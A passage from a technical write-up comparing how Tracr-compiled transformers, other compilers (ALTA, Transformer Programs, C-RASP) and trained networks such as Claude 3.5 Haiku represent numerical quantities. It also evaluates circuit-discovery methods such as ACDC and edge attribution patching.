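| Same, zero ablation | 43% | 100% | at most 11% |
| Accuracy with all components outside the circuit mean-ablated | 0% | 53% | 63–100% |
| Same, zero-ablated | 13% | 25% | 53–100% |

In the first three rows, the effect is the percentage of outputs that changed. In the `pair_balance` model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed three-quarters of the outputs, but patching the same components changed none.

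The training method allows a component outside the circuit to add, say, 0.2 to every answer while another part of the model subtracts it. Patching leaves this constant unchanged, so training doesn't penalise it. Zero-ablating the component removes the constant and makes every numerical answer wrong by 0.2. In a categorical model, the same shift in one output score often leaves the highest-scoring category unchanged. Gupta and colleagues give this difference in scoring as the reason numerical tasks are more sensitive.

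The fraction model's accuracy of 0 per cent depends on the strict tolerance. With all components outside the circuit mean-ablated, 29 per cent of its answers were within 0.1 of the originals, 84 per cent within 0.25 and 99 per cent within 0.5. The last figure isn't impressive, because a model that always answered 1/2 would be within 0.5 of every fraction. Mean-ablating many components at once can also push a model into states it never normally enters, and Gupta and colleagues expect realistic models to have the same problem.

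These results concern numerical outputs. The new transformers don't have to store intermediate numbers in single dimensions as Tracr does, so the experiment doesn't show how well each intervention handles a number inside the model.

#### Gradient-based methods

Gupta and colleagues also compared ACDC with several gradient-based methods. Edge attribution patching applies the slope estimate to every edge at once. They tested its basic form and a version that uses integrated gradients with ten sample points.

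| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC has the higher score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 54% | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |

The percentages compare a randomly chosen ACDC score with a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half. Basic edge attribution patching did much worse than ACDC, while the version with integrated gradients did about as well. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the integrated-gradients version is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant difference across 16 models doesn't show that.

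They found very small gradients in the models, which might explain the poor results of the basic version. They suggest that training to perfect accuracy under patching may have caused this. Something similar happens in Tracr's discretising MLPs, where the slope disappears at the known values and a path between them recovers the effect. However, the new models don't contain Tracr's weights, and 14 of the 16 programs are categorical. For those 14, the method used cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as a model becomes more confident in the right answer. The comparison therefore supports the general warning about gradients at exact answers, but doesn't measure the effect of numerical encoding.

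#### Later models

Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, including a fraction program for longer sequences. They also changed the training method to patch a random subset of the components outside the circuit together, half of them on average, instead of one at a time. This discourages the model from using one such component as a backup for another, which single patches wouldn't reveal.

These results date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, Sun and Toneva used the InterpBench technique to produce variants of their permutation-checking programs, all at least 96 per cent accurate. These programs output only true or false, so the experiment doesn't test whether attribution methods can recover numerical variables.

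## How other compilers and trained networks represent numbers

Some of Tracr's failures come from its code, such as the fractions missing from its value sets. Others follow from the encoding itself, so any system that stores a number as the size of one activation would share them. Comparing Tracr with systems that store numbers in the same way but process them differently helps separate these two kinds of failure. Trained networks show how realistic the encoding is, because they learn how to store numbers during training.

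### ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presented a language and compiler that build on RASP and Tracr. ALTA programs can contain loops, because all the layers of a compiled model share weights. Like Tracr, ALTA stores a categorical variable as a one-hot vector and a numerical variable in a single dimension, and its models leave out layer normalisation.

Tracr infers which values a number can take, whereas an ALTA programmer lists them as "buckets". Each MLP in ALTA has four layers. The first two convert the number into a one-hot vector marking the nearest bucket, and the last two apply the program's transition rules. The one-hot vector exists only inside the MLP, so the number needs only one dimension of the residual stream.

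A transition rule has conditions and a result, such as "if `done` is 0 and `done_left` is 1, set `done` to 1". Each rule gets one hidden unit:

```
hidden = clip(conditions met + 1 - N)
```

N is the number of conditions in the rule, and `clip` keeps the result between 0 and 1. The unit is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. Tracr's lookup tables for two variables use the same arithmetic with N fixed at 2, and need a unit for every pair of values. An ALTA rule can have any number of conditions and can leave out variables that don't matter.

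This design removes several of Tracr's limits:

| Limit in Tracr | ALTA |
|---|---|
| The list of possible averages leaves out values such as 2/3 | The programmer can list every value |
| A numerical aggregate can average only 0s and 1s | An aggregate can average any numbers |
| Negative tokens become 0 when converted to numbers | The input layer can write numbers directly |
| A function of two numbers must be a weighted sum | A rule can have conditions on several numbers |
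| Non-linear functions need a finite list of inputs | Same limit |
| Keys and queries can't be numerical | Same limit |

Only the last two rows concern the encoding itself. Shaw and colleagues call the need for a finite list a current limitation of their framework, which has little support for numerical computation.

ALTA also handles categorical averages more safely than Tracr. A categorical aggregate is undefined unless it selects exactly one position, and ALTA's interpreter raises an exception if a later operation uses an undefined value. That exception would expose the faulty mean of [1, 2, 3], which Tracr's optional check misses.

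Tracr is still better at weighted sums, which ALTA has to compute with rules. A weighted sum of two counts from 0 to 20 takes up to 441 rules.

#### Savings from sparse rules

The largest reduction Shaw and colleagues report is for SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP. The reduction is relative to a table of all the combinations, since they didn't compile the same program with Tracr. The model also needs up to 512 layers, because the program breaks the task into many small steps.

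Rules save the most when few combinations matter. To check whether a ten-letter string is one of 50,000 known words, a full table would need 26¹⁰ entries, or about 140 trillion, while ALTA would need 50,000 rules. Rules save much less for multiplication. With two categorical counts from 0 to 20 and an output that starts at 0, rules can skip the pairs whose product is 0, but the other 400 of the 441 pairs still need rules.

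Sparse rules can even require more hidden units. Shaw and colleagues wrote an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a programming language with a single instruction. The number of hidden units in their interpreter grows with the cube of the number of possible memory values, while in an earlier hand-designed transformer for a restricted form of SUBLEQ it grows only logarithmically.

Their program for adding whole numbers of any length doesn't use numerical variables. It stores each digit as a category and uses 884 rules to work through the digits one layer at a time. The compiled model correctly added every pair tested, with numbers of up to 50 digits.

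#### Counting ones

One ALTA program determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It counts the 1s the same way Tracr does, but with a start token in place of BOS, and the MLP then checks whether the count is odd.

The compiled model was correct on all test strings, which had up to 40 digits. Near 40, neighbouring reciprocals are only about 0.0006 apart. Tracr uses the same reciprocals, but at its default exactness its numerical counts go wrong from 7 onwards. These early errors therefore come from Tracr's wide ramps, but any compiler that counts with reciprocals must distinguish smaller differences as counts grow.

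Shaw and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on this task, using strings of at most 20 digits. All eight versions were perfect on these strings, but only 48 to 52 per cent accurate on strings with more than 20 ones, which is about chance. The versions they examined more closely ended up giving the same answer to every string with too many ones. A discretising MLP would behave similarly, because its output is constant beyond the last listed value. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show how the trained models store the count.

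### Attention that adds

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs, whose architecture is restricted so that researchers can convert a trained model into Python code. According to *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), each variable in these models is categorical or numerical, as in Tracr, but numerical attention adds the values at the selected positions instead of averaging them.

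Counting then takes one step, in which a head selects the matching positions and adds 1 for each. This step needs no BOS token, reciprocal or discretising MLP, and neighbouring counts are always 1 apart. Softmax attention therefore causes the crowding of large counts in Tracr, and a single axis can hold large counts without crowding them.

Lee and colleagues inspected learned programs for a histogram task, in which the model outputs how often each token occurs. One program scored perfectly on its sampled test set but failed on seven copies of the token 4. It counted to seven correctly but answered 6, because no training example had required the answer 7 and the model had no label for it.

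They retrained the model with more examples of large counts. Five versions, trained from different random seeds, then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. To choose an answer, the model multiplies each number by a learned weight for each label, adds the results and picks the highest total. For seven copies of 4, one retrained program computes these scores:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
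|---|---|---|
| Count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| Sum of the counts at all seven positions, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count alone favours the wrong answer. The program gets the right one by also using a second number, here the square of the count.

A harder task was to list the tokens from most to least frequent. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the correct answer is [4, 3, 1], but a learned program returned [4, 4, 1]. One head correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 for second place, 15.9 to 15.8. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program returned 4 again. A researcher who verified only that the program stores correct counts would have missed this error.

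Transformer Programs can also need large lookup tables, because their MLPs map combinations of variables to categories. In a hand-written solution to the ranking task, Lee and colleagues needed a table whose size grows roughly as Nⱽ for N positions and V different tokens. Seven positions and six tokens would give about 118,000 entries.

### Counts without a list of values

C-RASP, a counting version of RASP, avoids lists of values altogether. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a definition in which `#` counts the positions so far where a condition holds. Programs can add, subtract and compare these counts, but not multiply them. A check for balanced brackets looks like this:

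```
opens    = #("[")
closes   = #("]")
negative = opens < closes
balanced = #(negative) == 0 and opens == closes
```

Unlike Tracr's version, this C-RASP program works for inputs of any length, because it compares whole numbers directly. But C-RASP can't express whether a count is odd, while Tracr and ALTA can up to a fixed maximum, because they use a finite list of counts and can assign any output to each one.

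C-RASP doesn't specify how a network would store its counts, and Jiang and colleagues learn programs from example strings, not from a network's weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from trained transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrite a small GPT-2-style model as a very long program, remove every part that has little effect on the output, and replace what is left with simple operations where possible.

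The models were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. The method found short programs for models that handled the longer inputs on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for every reported model that couldn't handle them. For one four-layer model that finds the most common letter in a string, the program shrank from about 16 million lines to three.

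That three-line program averages the one-hot tokens to get each letter's share, then outputs the letter with the largest share. Tracr's later layers can't use such an average, but the trained model treats it as a set of fractions and has no separate `is_x` variable.

#### The BOS token as a unit

A program extracted from a bracket-matching model is even closer to Tracr's counting method. The model reads strings of "a" (open) and "b" (close) nested at most four deep, and predicts which symbols may come next. Its attention averages all the tokens so far, including BOS. For "aabb", this gives:

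| | BOS | a | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of BOS | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Share of "a" | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Share of "b" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| ("a" − "b") / BOS | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the nesting depth. BOS occurs once, so its share at each position is the share of one token. The model allows another "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of BOS, which requires no division. Tracr also measures counts against the BOS token, but it converts the reciprocal into a count with a separate step for each possible value.

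Huang and colleagues write their programs in terms of tokens and positions, which is partly why the shares appear as tidy lists. Inside the network, the embedding matrix spreads the shares over many dimensions. A linear map can recover the network's activations from the shares, but a share doesn't necessarily have its own axis.

Their method also requires that a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation with little effect on the output. This was usually true of models that handled longer inputs. In these models, normalisation doesn't destroy numerical magnitudes the way it would in a typical Tracr model.

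### Different magnitudes for different items

Some trained networks use magnitude for a different purpose. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector, so this vector must contain the whole sequence by the end of the input.

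Csordás and colleagues found that the smallest networks store all the tokens in the same directions, each at a different scale. They call this an "onion representation" because each token forms a layer that has to be peeled away. Decimal digits work in a similar way. Reading the 3 in 7.3 requires removing the 7 first, which no weighted sum can do.

They tested this by changing one token in the stored vector and checking whether the network then produced the changed sequence. One test assumes that each position has its own subspace, another that each pair of neighbouring tokens does, and the onion test changes a token at its position's scale:

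| Size of the network's vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Different scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In Tracr, the direction identifies the variable and the magnitude gives its value. The small recurrent networks instead use magnitude to identify the position and direction to identify the token, so a probe for one direction would pick up a mixture of several items, and zeroing that direction would damage all of them.

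Larger networks came closer to Tracr's arrangement. In the largest, each position had its own subspace, made up of whole dimensions of the vector, but these subspaces hold tokens rather than quantities. Recurrent networks of this type also have gates that control each dimension separately, which may encourage them to store information along individual dimensions, while a transformer's residual stream has no such gates. The onion test works fairly well on the large networks too, so its success alone doesn't rule out separate subspaces.

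### A character count on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how a large language model represents a count. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length.

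Linear regression on the activations after an early layer explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in this count, so by that test the count resembles a Tracr variable. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 per cent of their variation. Tracr would use one dimension for a numerical count, or 150 for a categorical one.

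The curve affects what a sparse autoencoder or similar tool would find. Gurnee and colleagues identified ten features for this one variable, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap and widen as the counts grow. The team began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress until they found these features.

The model also uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made its predictions worse, mainly where a new line was due. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

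#### Why one axis isn't enough

To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the current count i with the line width k. If each is a number on one axis, the attention score is proportional to their product, which keeps rising with k and has no peak where the two match. Tracr forbids numerical keys for the same reason. A circle is the simplest curve that solves the problem:

```
one axis:  score = i · k
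circle:    score = cos(θ(k - i - ε))
```

On a circle, θ is the angle between neighbouring counts, and the head can rotate one set of points by any amount. The score then peaks at k = i + ε, when the line has ε characters left. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the model's more complicated curves in this way. Several heads use different offsets because a single head can confuse, for example, 5 remaining characters with 17.

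The other reason is resolution. Representing 150 counts on one axis requires either a very large range of magnitudes or very small gaps between counts. Layer normalisation makes this worse by compressing differences between large values. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors much longer.

The model's count is still much less precise than Tracr's. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the exact count, its typical error was about five characters.

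### When a single axis is realistic

These results suggest that Tracr's encoding is most realistic for quantities that have a small range and that later layers only add or compare with a threshold. Two such quantities in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku are the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for values from 1 to 15, the model represents them in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. The next word fits if the number of characters left minus the word's length is at least zero, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Tracr's bracket program similarly subtracts one fraction from another and tests the sign.

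The compressed sorting model of Lindner and colleagues, which seems to have replaced a one-hot position with a single number, also had a small range to represent. In both cases, however, training found the direction that represents the number, and that direction isn't reserved for the number as it would be in Tracr.

Single attention heads can resemble Tracr even when the model's final representation of a count doesn't. In the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the outputs of each main counting head lie almost on a straight line, and the heads' outputs add up to the curve that represents the count. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line of text, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The newline's share of attention therefore carries information about the distance from the start of the line, much as the BOS token's share encodes a count in Tracr.

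The newline is a less reliable reference point than Tracr's BOS token. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@", a marker used in code diffs, into ordinary text without changing the line's length. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.
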